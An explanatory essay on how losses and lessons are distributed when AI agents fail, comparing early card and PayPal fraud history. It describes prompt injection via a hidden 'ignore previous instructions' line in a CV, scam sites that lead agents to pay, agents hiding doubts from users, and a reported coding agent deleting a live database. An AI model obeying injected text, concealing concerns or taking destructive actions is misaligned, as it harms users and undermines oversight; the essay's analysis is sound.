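# Who captures the lessons when early AI adopters absorb the losses

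## What is lost, and what is learned, when an AI agent fails?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as buying goods, sending email or running code, on someone's behalf. A developer usually builds one by connecting a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT, to a browser, an inbox, a payment account or a computer's command line. OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. It used a web browser the way a person does, by typing, clicking and scrolling, according to *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists.

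Early adopters are the people and small firms who use AI agents before anyone understands well how the agents fail. When an agent wastes, leaks or destroys something of theirs, they usually bear the loss. The failure also produces knowledge of what went wrong, which is often worth more to someone else: the company that sells the agent (its vendor), a competing vendor, a security firm, a regulator, or a criminal looking for the next victim.

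### How an agent's failure differs from a wrong answer

If a chatbot recommends a fraudulent shop, a person still has to open the site, look at it and decide to pay. An agent that holds the person's payment details can do all of that itself. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, makes the same distinction. Generative AI makes text or images for people to use, while agentic AI connects to other software and can plan and act without a person stepping in. People therefore have fewer chances to catch a mistake before it does damage, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

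The damage from a failure depends heavily on what the agent can access. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events, describes agent failures as failures of a whole system, in which the model's behaviour combines with credentials (passwords, access keys, card details), tools, untrusted content and the authority a user has handed over. An agent that misreads "tidy up my files" can do little harm if it can only read them, but if it can delete them, the damage may be permanent. In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Money sent by instant transfer is also hard to recover.

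An agent can fail without anybody attacking it. Hadfield and Koh compare an agent's instructions to an incomplete contract, because no user can write down every preference in advance. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might switch off security updates because they require restarts. In Kumar and colleagues' catalogue, 92 events involved no attacker, and in 87 of those a real party suffered a consequence.

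Attackers cause other failures deliberately. The best-known technique is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of software that scores job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the software to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the software may comply. This can happen because a language model receives its developer's instructions and the stranger's document as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no internal marker separating commands from other material. Developers can train models to resist and can filter suspicious text, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody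 will ever fully fix the weakness. The post recommends limiting what an agent can do once it has read something from an outsider.

Fraudsters can also trick agents without hidden commands. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites, with the fake reviews and surprise fees that work on people, and sent agents running on six language models to do ordinary errands there. Depending on the model, the agents took the harmful step, such as making a payment, in 11% to 35% of attempts. Most of the six were their makers' smaller, cheaper models, and the researchers had no human shoppers for comparison. The results therefore show that the problem exists, but not how the strongest agents would do or whether people would do better.

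Test results like these are evidence of a weakness, but they don't show realized harm, which is a consequence that a real party suffered. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells agent-security products, found realized harm in only 5 of the 285 events that came from vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations, against 179 of the 202 that came from attacks in the wild and failures with no attacker. Their catalogue contains only what people chose to publish, so it can't give a failure rate for agents in general. The distinction between weakness and harm still matters for tracing financial losses, because if a researcher finds a weakness before it causes harm, there is nobody to compensate.

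### A constructed example: $400 for a camera

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a refurbished camera for no more than $400. (This case is invented, but all its elements appear in the work of Wu and colleagues.) The agent follows a sponsored search result to a shop that displays a well-known retailer's logo, and finds the camera listed for exactly $400. At checkout, the shop requests a bank transfer to a private individual. The agent's reasoning trace, the text a model generates as it works through a task, includes a remark that the payee looks odd, then one that the price is within the user's limit. The agent sends the money and reports that the camera is on its way, but the camera does not exist.

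Here is roughly how things stand a week later, once the user has complained to the vendor and the bank.

| Party | What it knows | What it is missing | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The $400 has gone and nothing has arrived | Why the agent paid, and whether other people lost money the same way | Down $400 |
| Agent's vendor | The pages the agent read, its reasoning and its actions, if staff open the record | Who runs the shop | No direct loss |
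| Bank | The receiving account, and any other complaints about it | What the user asked for and what the agent saw | No direct loss, some staff time |
| Rival vendor | Nothing | That anything happened | No change |
| Fraudster | This page and this payment request worked, perhaps on an agent | Which part of the page mattered | Up $400, less the cost of the advert and the site |
| Regulator | At most, one complaint about a missing camera | That software made the purchase | No change |

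The vendor can see the most about a failure because it holds the activity log, the stored record of what an agent read, decided and did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what a full log contains: the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, the web pages the agent read, its reasoning trace and every action it took. The user typically sees much less. Wu and colleagues examined 220 runs in which an agent went along with a scam after a specific concern had surfaced in its last steps. In 164 of them, the concern appeared in the agent's reasoning but in none of the messages it wrote along the way. The camera buyer could therefore lose $400 to a shop and never learn that the agent's own record had described it as suspicious.

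That log is useful only if someone reads it before it is deleted. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved business customers could arrange for no storage. The records may therefore be gone by the time someone complains. Even a complete log can mislead, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its action. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that when several agents share a job, fragmented logs make it hard to tell which component caused the error.

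The regulator's position is worse than the table suggests. Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news stories and voluntary reports, and a missing camera wouldn't make the news. An incident-sharing scheme, which collects reports of failures and passes on the lessons, could fill the gap, but Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find.

Only the user lost money, and the bank can probably decline to refund the $400. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), US law presumes that a transfer was authorized if the consumer gave the agent the credentials to make payments, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. The user would have had more room to dispute a purchase that never arrived if the agent had used a credit card. The law is less settled on whether the vendor owes anything. In June,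 Fortune (2026) quoted a person who described liability for unintended agent purchases as "wide open right now", with companies negotiating it among themselves.

### Four kinds of lesson

A lesson here means usable knowledge drawn from a failure. The camera purchase could yield four kinds, which are useful to different people.

The vendor can use a *fix*, a change that stops the failure from recurring. For example, the agent could compare the payee's name with the shop's and ask the user before paying if they don't match. Fixes need testing because intuition is a poor guide to which ones work. When Wu and colleagues told agents that their payments were real and irreversible, the deception rate barely changed. Adding one sentence to the user's request, warning that some websites may be scams, cut the rate by 24 percentage points. The same sentence also lowered the agents' completion rate on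 honest websites by 3 percentage points, so this fix would make the agent slightly less useful to every customer.

A *warning sign* helps someone recognise the same trouble elsewhere. Examples are the shop's web address and the number of the receiving account, which the bank could block. These soon stop being useful because scam sites don't last long. A more general sign, such as a request to pay a famous brand by sending money to a private person, stays useful for longer.

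The fraudster learns an *attack method*. Knowing only that one page got paid is enough to build another for a copycat attack, which reuses a method from an earlier attack. Published research can also help fraudsters refine their methods. The agents that Wu and colleagues tested went ahead in 28% of scams that involved payments, but in only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a digital wallet. Vendors can use this finding to decide where to add checks, but fraudsters can also use it to choose scams that ask for payments. A method that works on one agent may also work on many others, since agents that share an underlying model can make the same mistakes.

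Finally, there is the *rule*, a requirement based on experience about how firms must behave or who must pay. A regulator might require human approval before an agent pays a new recipient. Rules tend to come last because a single missing camera proves very little, and somebody has to collect enough cases to show a pattern.

### Why the knowledge spreads and the loss stays put

Any number of people can use the same knowledge without using it up. Suppose the vendor adds its check on payees, which stops 500 similar payments over the following year and saves other customers $200,000. A rival vendor may notice the new approval screen, guess the reason for it and build the same thing without any of its own customers being robbed. Economists call this a spillover, a benefit that reaches people who did not pay for it. Here the first user paid by losing $400, and got little in return beyond a safer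 agent if they use it again.

Lessons from a failure do not spread automatically. In the camera case, the vendor has the log and the bank has the account number, so neither can see the whole fraud alone. A vendor can also use its findings to improve its own product without sharing them, and may prefer to keep them private if publishing them would embarrass it or help a competitor.

A loss stays with the person who suffers it until someone provides redress, which means whatever puts a harmed person right, such as a refund, compensation, a repair or restored access to an account. Sometimes a company provides redress out of goodwill or because a contract requires it. Otherwise, it depends on a liability rule, which decides who must bear a loss. Under negligence, a firm is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it is liable for the harm however careful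 it was. A reimbursement rule is narrower and makes a bank or payment firm repay a customer's fraud loss, up to set limits.

The usual worry about repaying users is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. A user who is certain of a refund may let an agent spend freely on sites that a cautious buyer would avoid. But vendors can be subject to moral hazard too. A company whose customers absorb every failed purchase has less reason to add an approval screen that slows its product down. Since the vendor can change the agent and the user mostly can't, a refund might well lead to more care overall, depending on how much each of them could have done to prevent the loss.

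A whole industry can learn from a failure while the victims get nothing, and a company can refund victims in full without ever asking what went wrong. So any case, whether it involves a stolen card number or an agent with a bank login, raises the separate questions of who learned from it and what the victims got back.

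## Is it ever right to let early users bear losses so that others can learn?

Some failures appear only when people put a product to real use. If that is true of AI agents, somebody has to go first, and holding agents back until they are safe could mean never finding out how they fail. Joshua Gans (2024) makes an economic version of this argument in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, using a model in which a launch can be worthwhile for society even when its first users should expect to lose.

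### A launch that loses at first

Gans imagines a planner who decides, on behalf of everyone, how widely people adopt AI in each of two periods. The adoption rate x runs from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b per period. If AI turns out to be harmful, each unit also does damage d, which is larger than b, so a planner who knew about the harm would set x to 0. At the start, the planner has only a prior probability µ that AI is harmful. Second-period gains count for a little less than immediate ones, so Gans multiplies them by a discount factor δ.

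The important assumption is that, if AI is harmful, the planner's chance of finding out during the first period equals the adoption rate. With no users the planner learns nothing, and with full adoption the planner is certain to find out.

Suppose that adoption is reversible, so the planner can withdraw AI after bad news. Full adoption then has an expected payoff of b − µd in the first period. In the second, the planner continues only if no harm appeared, which has probability 1 − µ, and collects b. The total is

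b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b

which is positive when µ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

Suppose a launch brings a benefit of b = 1 per period, harm would cause a loss of d = 3, the probability of harm is µ = 0.4, and the discount factor is δ = 0.9. The first period has an expected loss of 0.2 (1 − 1.2). The second has an expected gain of 0.54 (0.9 × 0.6), because use continues only if the system proves harmless, so the total is +0.34. A planner who ignored the value of learning would refuse any launch with a probability of harm above 33%. Including that value raises the limit to 49%.

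The 2024 draft has d − δb in the denominator of that threshold, but its own payoff expression gives d + δb. The minus sign would raise the limit to about 90% and allow launches with heavy expected losses, though the error doesn't change the direction of the argument. Gans (2025), the journal version under the same title, also concludes that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible.

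Small trials do badly in this model. If a quarter of people adopt and nothing goes wrong, the probability of harm falls from 40% to 33%, which leaves the planner indifferent between continuing and stopping. The trial has lost 0.05 and brought no benefit. But this result comes from assuming that the chance of discovery depends on the share of people who adopt rather than their number. A fault that hits one user in a thousand would almost certainly show up among ten thousand users, even if millions more were waiting to adopt. The opinion piece *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small-scale experiments that find harms while the damage can still be limited. That advice probably suits agents better than the model's all-or-nothing launch.

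### When there is no going back

If adoption is irreversible, everyone who adopts AI in the first period must keep using it in the second. With the same numbers, full adoption now loses 0.38, because the expected loss of 0.2 recurs. Every smaller roll-out loses too, so the planner should not adopt AI.

Irreversibility doesn't always rule out a launch. With b, d and δ unchanged, a partial roll-out is worthwhile as long as the probability of harm is below about 37%. At 30%, a planner who could never learn would adopt fully, but one who can learn should start with about 59% of people and wait for more information. These figures come from the draft's payoff expression because its printed formula for the best roll-out contains another error. Irreversibility therefore makes an optimistic planner more cautious, but a mildly pessimistic one may still adopt a little in order to learn.

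"Reversible" here means only that people can stop using the product, not that they can recover what they lost. A firm whose coding agent deletes a database can cancel its subscription, but the database may still be gone. Being able to withdraw a product protects the people who would have used it later.

### Finding harm without users

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman give the opposite advice. In their model, evidence of harm emerges over time, however few sectors use the technology. People therefore learn nothing extra from early use, and they risk getting locked into something harmful. In the worked example, the technology has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster, which would take 20 years to appear on average, and half of the sectors using it by then could not switch back. The best path to full adoption takes about 40 years. If the technology improves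 faster, the best path takes almost 60 years, because the potential damage grows with the technology's capabilities.

These numbers are illustrative. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help society learn, but they leave that possibility to future work. They therefore disagree with Gans mostly on the factual question of how much harm people can discover without real users.

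Gans's model gives a rough idea of how reliable laboratory tests must be to justify delaying a launch. Suppose the planner waits one period while the product is tested. If the tests are certain to reveal any harm, waiting is worth 0.54, compared with 0.34 for launching at once, and nobody suffers the first-period loss. If the tests might miss the harm, waiting is still better as long as they would catch it at least 72% of the time.

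Testing clearly works for some agent failures. Wu and colleagues used rebuilt websites to show that agents are vulnerable to payment scams, and no shopper lost money. A vendor that skips such tests can't say that only its customers could have revealed the problem. Other failures are harder to test for in advance. Gans points out that laboratory tests can miss how people change their behaviour after a launch, and fraudsters have more reason to design scams for agents once many agents are shopping.

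*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. It shows that when a regulator can't tell what a firm is learning, society gets the best guaranteed result if the regulator caps how fast the firm can scale up and adjusts the cap as news comes in. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial and, after a trial, use the results to decide whether to release the product or withdraw it. Either policy could shrink the group that goes first, but neither compensates that group for its losses.

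### What the first users would need

Gans's planner adds everybody's gains and losses into one total, which doesn't show one person's loss if someone else gains more. We can see who loses by splitting the users into two groups of equal size, one that uses the product only in the first period and one only in the second. One unit in the example stands for $100.

| Average result per person | Product is harmless (60%) | Product is harmful (40%) | Expected value today |
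|---|---|---|---|
| First users | +$100 | −$200 | −$20 |
| Later users | +$100 | $0, because the vendor has withdrawn it | +$54 |

The launch is still worth $34 overall, but the first users expect to lose $20 so that later ones can expect to gain $54. One remedy is to give each first user $20 in advance, perhaps as a lower price. The vendor could recover the money from later customers, which would still leave $34.

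This compensates the first users only on average. If the product is harmful, they still lose $180 after the discount. The damage is also unlikely to fall evenly. An average of $300 might mean that one user in a hundred loses $30,000, and a $20 discount is almost worthless to that person.

A stronger promise is that the first users, as a group, will not end up worse off whatever happens. Somebody must then pay $200 per user if the product proves harmful, an expected cost of $80 per user. Later users can't provide that money, because there are none if the product proves harmful. The lesson saves potential later users from a loss but produces no income. The money has to come from a fund set up before the launch, an insurer that covers many products, or a vendor with other revenue.

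Even averaged over both cases, the later users' $54 doesn't cover the $80. It would if there were twice as many later users, so a small first group is easier to compensate than a large one. The vendor could also reduce the damage by limiting what the agent can spend or delete. If those limits cut the average damage from $300 to $250, the first users would break even on average without any payment, though the unlucky ones would still need redress.

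### Are early adopters paid already?

A vendor could object that early adopters chose to take the risk and are already rewarded for it, since they get the product before everyone else and often pay less.

The $20 loss already includes the early benefits. A better objection is that people value the agent differently. The average value is $100, but anyone who values it at more than $120 expects to come out ahead, and these people are the most likely to sign up first. Firms can also gain skills from an early trial. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of business adoption, treats a limited pilot as rational when the capability it builds will outlast the current generation of AI models. An enthusiast who understands the odds may be owed nothing in advance.

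Buyers often don't know the odds of harm. Suppose the vendor's own tests suggest a 40% chance of harm, while a buyer assumes 10%. The buyer expects to gain $70 and will sign up at full price, although the vendor's figures imply an expected loss of $20. Both the price and the consent then rest on a mistake that the vendor could have corrected. Experience may not correct it. In most of the runs that Wu and colleagues examined, the agent never mentioned its doubts about a scam in the messages it wrote, and a single user can't see how often the same thing happens to others.

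When the vendor doesn't know the odds either, a person can still knowingly accept the risk if the vendor admits this and explains what the agent can access and who will bear a loss. A software company that tries a coding agent on a copy of its data comes close to accepting risk this way, but a consumer who switches on a shopping feature in a familiar app probably doesn't.

Even good consent can't cover outsiders, such as customers whose records were in a database that an agent deleted. Accepting a risk also doesn't always mean agreeing to bear the whole loss. Drivers, for example, know that crashes happen but still expect a careless driver who hits them to pay for the damage.

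### Why people who know the risks may wait

Better information about the risk may lead people to let someone else go first. Economists study this with "bandit" problems, named after slot machines, in which a player chooses repeatedly between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one whose value becomes clear only through trying it. In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) extended the problem to several players who learn from one another's attempts. Each has a reason to hold back and let the others experiment. But the prospect of others experimenting later also makes it worthwhile to produce useful information sooner, which is known as the encouragement effect.

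Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, derive formulas for how large the shortfall can be. Suppose the safe option pays 1 per period, while the risky one pays 2 on average if it is good and nothing if it is bad. With one plausible setting for patience and the speed of learning, ten cooperating players would keep experimenting until the chance that the risky option was good fell to one in twelve. If they all follow the same self-interested strategy, they stop at one in three, as a lone player would. Keller and colleagues also find that, when players take turns experimenting, the group learns faster if they share the burden more equally.

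Others can learn from failures in the same way. Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, give the example of lithium-ion batteries in aircraft. After the batteries were suspected of causing fires aboard Boeing's 787 Dreamliners, Airbus went back to an older type for its A350. Airbus was able to learn of the risk from Boeing's trouble without having fires of its own.

Those who learn by watching others experiment can lose much less than those who experiment themselves. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) measures a player's loss as the payoff missed by not always choosing the best option. For a player who explores alone, this loss keeps growing, though ever more slowly. A free rider can keep it below a fixed amount, in some cases by seeing only which options the explorer chooses, not how they turn out. A rival that copies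 a vendor's new approval screen is in a similar position. But when players have different needs, the free rider also has to know the explorers' circumstances and results, which for AI agents would mean access to something like the activity log.

Spreading news of failures more widely doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Innovation adoption by forward-looking social learners*, Frick and Ishii (2024) model a large market in which consumers learn from reports of failure and can't undo a purchase. If these consumers are patient and not too optimistic, some of them wait for others to buy. Beyond a certain point, making reports easier to share causes more waiting, which slows adoption and leaves consumers no better off on average.

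Informed users may try new products too little because nobody pays them for what others learn, while Acemoglu and Lensman show that firms move too fast if they count only part of the damage they cause. Making the vendor repay first users would help with both problems, because users would risk less by trying the product and a careless launch would cost the vendor more. Too much liability could slow useful innovation. But a vendor that expects a launch to be worth $34 overall, after counting the first users' losses, should be able to use some of that value to repay them.

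## Who learned from early card and internet fraud?

Cash machines were an early test of whether firms are more careful when they have to repay their customers. By the 1980s, a US bank generally had to refund a withdrawal that its customer hadn't made, while a British bank could usually refuse. Both countries had similar machines and many similar frauds.

### Who paid for a disputed withdrawal

US law caps what customers can lose when somebody else uses their card. For credit cards the cap is $50, and the bank has to prove that it is entitled to even that much. The statute's text on GovInfo, the US government's publications site, dates the cap to October 1970, though many accounts credit it to the Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974. The 1974 Act added a procedure for disputing billing errors, including charges for goods that never arrived. Customers generally have 60 days to start a dispute,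 but the $50 cap has no reporting deadline, according to America's Credit Unions' *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser*.

Debit cards and cash machines come under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its rules, known as Regulation E. These do set reporting deadlines, which Benton (2025) explains in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. Customers who report a lost or stolen card within two business days of noticing can lose at most $50. If they take longer, they can lose up to $500. If they still haven't reported the theft 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing it, they can also lose everything taken from then until they report it, provided the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented those losses.

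A customer's loss can depend more on when the money is stolen than on how much. Suppose a customer notices on Monday that a card is missing but tells the bank only on Friday. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, the customer can lose $500. If the two amounts are reversed, the customer can lose only $150, because most of the money was taken before the two days were up.

A customer's carelessness, such as writing the PIN on the card, doesn't raise these limits. If the bank needs up to 45 days to investigate, it must usually credit the disputed money in the meantime, holding back no more than $50, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers*. The dollar limits haven't risen since 1978, so inflation has made them more generous to customers.

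British customers around 1990 had much less protection. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) reports that when customers complained of "phantom withdrawals", which they denied making, banks insisted that their systems could not be at fault, so the customer must be lying, mistaken or the victim of a friend or relative. *Liability and Computer Security*, also by Anderson, describes a police constable who came home from holiday to find six withdrawals, totalling £460, that he didn't remember making. When he complained, his bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception. The bank had another 150 to 200 disputed transactions and had investigated none of them. The constable was convicted, and cleared his name on appeal only in 1996.

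Citibank had tried the same defence in New York in 1980, in a case brought by Dorothy Judd, a customer. The judge ruled that the defence placed "an unmeetable burden of proof" on her. Anderson treats this ruling as the origin of the US refund rules, though Congress had passed the Act two years earlier.

### What British banks failed to find out

Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, was an expert witness for customers who sued the banks. According to *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (Anderson, 2015), 2,000 people claimed £2 million from 13 banks, or about £1,000 each. To prepare for the case, he interviewed former bank employees and criminals and studied victims' statements. He found that most phantom withdrawals came from program errors, cards stolen in the post and thefts by bank staff, and that hardly any of the thefts had required code-breaking.

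Refusing refunds helped keep the banks ignorant of the fraud. In Hastings, a bank clerk issued an extra card on a customer's account and used it to make 43 withdrawals of £200, or £8,600 in total. The bank didn't believe the customer when she complained, and it discovered the thief only because he confessed. Branches turned away many other complainants, and without central records of complaints the banks could not monitor patterns of fraud properly.

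Banks also misread the evidence they had. They expected a security fault to produce withdrawals scattered around the country, so they blamed customers when the disputed withdrawals happened near their homes. But thefts by local bank staff also produced withdrawals near customers' homes. Official estimates of the error rate were unreliable too. In June 1992, the minister responsible for banks said that errors affected at most two transactions in three million. As the lawsuit progressed, the figure rose in stages to one in 34,000, and Anderson guessed that the true rate was about one in 10,000.

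British banks were slow to learn from failures abroad, too. A dismissed technician in New York stole more than $80,000 by watching people type their PINs, collecting their discarded receipts, and copying the full account numbers from the receipts onto blank cards. Several years after reports of that fraud, two men in England were using the same trick. The bank they mainly targeted didn't stop printing full account numbers until mid-1992, after Anderson had repeated the fraud on television, and another bank kept printing them into 1993.

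Criminals passed their knowledge on more effectively. One large British bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card itself, without tying it to the account number. A thief could therefore put a victim's account number on his own card and withdraw the victim's money with his own PIN. Criminals took 15 years to work this out, but one of the two men who did then wrote a document about it that appears to have circulated in British prisons.

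### How strong is the comparison?

Security researchers often use this history to argue that banks take better care when they bear the losses. Schneier (2005), in *Economics of Information Security*, cites British and Dutch cash machines, where banks lacked the incentive to prevent fraud because they could pass the cost to customers. Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, writes that US banks suffered much less fraud and spent less on security, but more effectively.

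There is little evidence for that stronger claim. The paper cites a survey of cash-machine fraud, but Anderson's research in the early 1990s had collected many cases, mostly British, not matched loss rates for the two countries. The cases may also be a skewed sample. British customers had to go to court to get their money back, which exposed the banks' failures, while an American who received a refund had little reason to sue.

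Anderson found that US banks spent less on security than British banks, though he had expected them to spend more because they bore the losses. British banks protected PINs with special hardware that kept them hidden even from the banks' own programmers, while most US banks used ordinary software. He concluded that British banks bought the hardware largely so they could cite it when they fought customers' claims. US banks in high-risk areas bought cameras, which could show who had taken the money.

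This interpretation is reasonable, but it came after the evidence, and nobody had designed the research to test it. In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) recalls that the spending gap still puzzled him in 2000, when the economist Hal Varian suggested moral hazard as the explanation, arguing that British banks had become careless because the law shielded them from losses.

The comparison is more informative about moral hazard among customers. British bankers predicted that automatic refunds would bring an avalanche of false claims. In the US, such claims cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year, according to a 1991 article that Anderson cites. Many US banks were small, so a large British bank would probably have lost more, but the figure gives little support to the bankers' prediction.

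### PayPal's expensive year

PayPal launched in October 1999 and let people send money to anyone with an email address. It grew from 12,000 users at the start of 2000 to 2.2 million six months later. Credit card payments reached the recipient's account within seconds, which made the service attractive to people with stolen card numbers.

PayPal usually bore the loss from fraudulent card payments through chargebacks. In a chargeback, a cardholder disputes a payment, the bank that issued the card reverses it, and the business that accepted the card loses the money unless it successfully challenges the claim. PayPal's *S-1* (2002), a stock-market filing, gives the company's payment volume and its provision for losses from fraud and disputes. The last column here divides one by the other.

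| Quarter | Payments ($ million) | Provision for losses ($ million) | Share of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2000 | 249 | 2.6 | 1.04% |
| July–September 2000 | 423 | 5.1 | 1.21% |
| October–December 2000 | 544 | 3.3 | 0.61% |
| January–March 2001 | 643 | 3.1 | 0.48% |
| April–June 2001 | 747 | 2.4 | 0.33% |
| July–September 2001 | 925 | 4.2 | 0.45% |
| October–December 2001 | 1,206 | 5.1 | 0.42% |
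| January–March 2002 | 1,460 | 6.9 | 0.47% |

PayPal's loss rate fell by almost three-quarters in nine months. In a Stanford University talk published as STVP's *Coping with fraud* (2024), a PayPal insider said that online payments at the time lost about 1% on average. By that estimate, PayPal had gone from worse than average to much better. The rate then stopped falling, and by early 2002 PayPal was setting aside more money for losses than at the height of the crisis.

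Part of the improvement came from a change in how people paid. The share of payments funded by credit card fell from 74% in the worst quarter to about 51% in the best, according to PayPal's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2002). Measured against card payments alone, the provision still fell substantially, from about 1.6% to 0.6%.

PayPal also learned more about some frauds than others. Chargebacks for stolen cards and other unauthorized payments fell from about $8.9 million on payments made in 2000 to $6.9 million in 2001, even though total payments almost tripled. A single wave of fraud between July and October 2000 accounted for $5.7 million of the first figure. Over the same period, chargebacks from disputes with sellers rose from $5.1 million to $16.9 million. Some increase was likely because PayPal was handling many more purchases, but detecting a stolen card is also a different problem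 from detecting a seller who won't deliver.

### How PayPal cut its losses

PayPal began by checking that people owned the bank accounts they wanted to use. It made two deposits of between 1 and 99 cents and asked the user to enter both amounts. A thief who had the account number but couldn't see the statement had roughly a one in 10,000 chance of guessing both. By June 2001, more than a quarter of accounts had passed this check, up from under 2% a year earlier. Users who hadn't passed it could spend only a limited amount by card.

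PayPal also wrote its own fraud-detection software. One system, ILYA, used the characteristics of accounts and payments to stop stolen money from entering or leaving. Another, IGOR, looked for suspicious relationships between accounts after money had entered. In an invented example, ten new accounts each send $200 to the same person, who immediately tries to withdraw all of it. Each payment looks normal by itself, so a shop that received only one of them could not have seen the suspicious pattern.

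When the software flagged an account, PayPal could freeze the money while staff investigated. This protected the company, but it also froze honest customers' money. Some sued in early 2002, alleging that PayPal had restricted legitimate accounts and been slow to release them. The company settled for $9.25 million in 2004.

PayPal tolerated some fraud. It raised the card limit for unverified users from $250 to $1,000 in June 2001 and to $2,000 for US users in April 2002, and warned investors that the second increase might lead to higher losses. A company that bears the losses from fraud has a reason to reduce it only until further checks would cost more, in lost business and staff time, than the fraud they prevent.

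PayPal was under pressure from MasterCard as well as from its own losses. In late 2000, MasterCard threatened to stop PayPal from accepting its cards unless it changed some of its practices. MasterCard later imposed a $313,600 fine for excessive chargebacks, and PayPal ended up paying it. Losing access to cards would have been far more serious than the fine, since cards funded most of PayPal's payments at the time. The threat came as losses were falling, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from bearing the losses and how much from fear of being cut off.

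### Shops that paid but could see very little

Ordinary online shops bore most of the losses from stolen cards too. In a physical shop, a signature generally protected the merchant, and the bank that had issued the card took the loss, but online shops had no signatures. Under its contracts, PayPal was likewise responsible for every chargeback unless it had the cardholder's physical signature.

Suppose a shop buys a camera for $360 and sells it online for $400 to someone with a stolen card. After the chargeback, the shop has lost the camera and the $400, and it usually owes a fee. It must sell nine more cameras at the same margin to recover what it paid for the stolen one. The cardholder gets a refund, and the issuing bank loses little beyond the time spent handling the dispute.

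The shop therefore had a strong reason to prevent fraud, but it could see only its own orders. It could compare the buyer's address with the bank's records or refuse suspicious orders, at the risk of turning away honest customers. The issuing bank knew far more about the cardholder's usual spending, but had less reason to act because the shop bore the loss.

The card networks tried to solve this by changing who paid. In the early 2000s, Visa and MasterCard introduced systems that sent online buyers to a page where the issuing bank could ask for a password. If a shop used the system, the bank generally took over the loss when a cardholder later denied making the purchase. This liability shift gave shops a reason to adopt the system and banks a reason to make the check work, though the extra step also led some buyers to abandon their purchases. The shift did not protect shops from complaints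 about faulty or missing goods.

The networks later used the same method to spread chip cards, in Britain from January 2005 and in the US from October 2015. A shop that couldn't read chips generally became liable for counterfeit-card fraud that a chip reader would have prevented. In Britain, fraud then moved towards online and telephone sales, where the chip gave no protection.

Better authentication can also make it easier to blame the customer. In 2000, the British security consultant Gladman and two colleagues warned that some banks' terms for telephone and online banking could make customers liable for transactions they had not authorised. Much like cash-machine users a decade earlier, these customers had no adequate way to protect themselves against that risk.

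### Where the knowledge went, and what customers got back

PayPal kept much of what it had learned. It applied for a patent on the deposit check, kept its detection software private and listed its experience with fraudsters among its advantages. It also believed that fraud had driven several current and former competitors to close or severely restrict their businesses. Those companies had also lost money to fraud, but some closed before they could use what they had learned. eBay, which owned a competing payment service, acquired PayPal and its knowledge in 2002 for about $1.5 billion.

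Former PayPal employees used some of the ideas at other companies. Peter Thiel, PayPal's chief executive, co-founded Palantir in 2003 to apply a similar combination of software and human investigators to intelligence work. Former PayPal staff later founded Signifyd, which sells fraud screening to online shops. Specialist firms had been selling such knowledge since before PayPal existed. HNC Software began scoring card payments for banks in the early 1990s, using patterns from many banks' transactions. One bank's loss could therefore help protect another if both paid for the service. PayPal also used outside scoring software alongside its own.

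The card networks were well placed to learn because they could compare chargebacks across a huge number of businesses. They used this information to fine merchants, change their rules and decide where to shift liability. Regulators learned less consistently. US lawmakers had set refund rules while cash machines were still fairly new, whereas the British government was repeating an implausibly low error rate in 1992. Even clear rules need enforcement, since US examiners still find banks applying the liability limits incorrectly, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error resolution and liability limitations under Regulations E and Z*.

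US cardholders fared better than most victims of a new technology. If they reported a card theft in time, they could usually recover all but $50 of the loss, and the card networks' policies often covered the rest. Anderson's *Claims Involving Electronic Payment Systems* notes that British banks eventually limited customers' liability for disputed cash-machine withdrawals to £50. But Anderson considered the accompanying change in the burden of proof cosmetic, because a bank could still reject a claim by stating that its computers had been working and that it knew of no fraud at the time.

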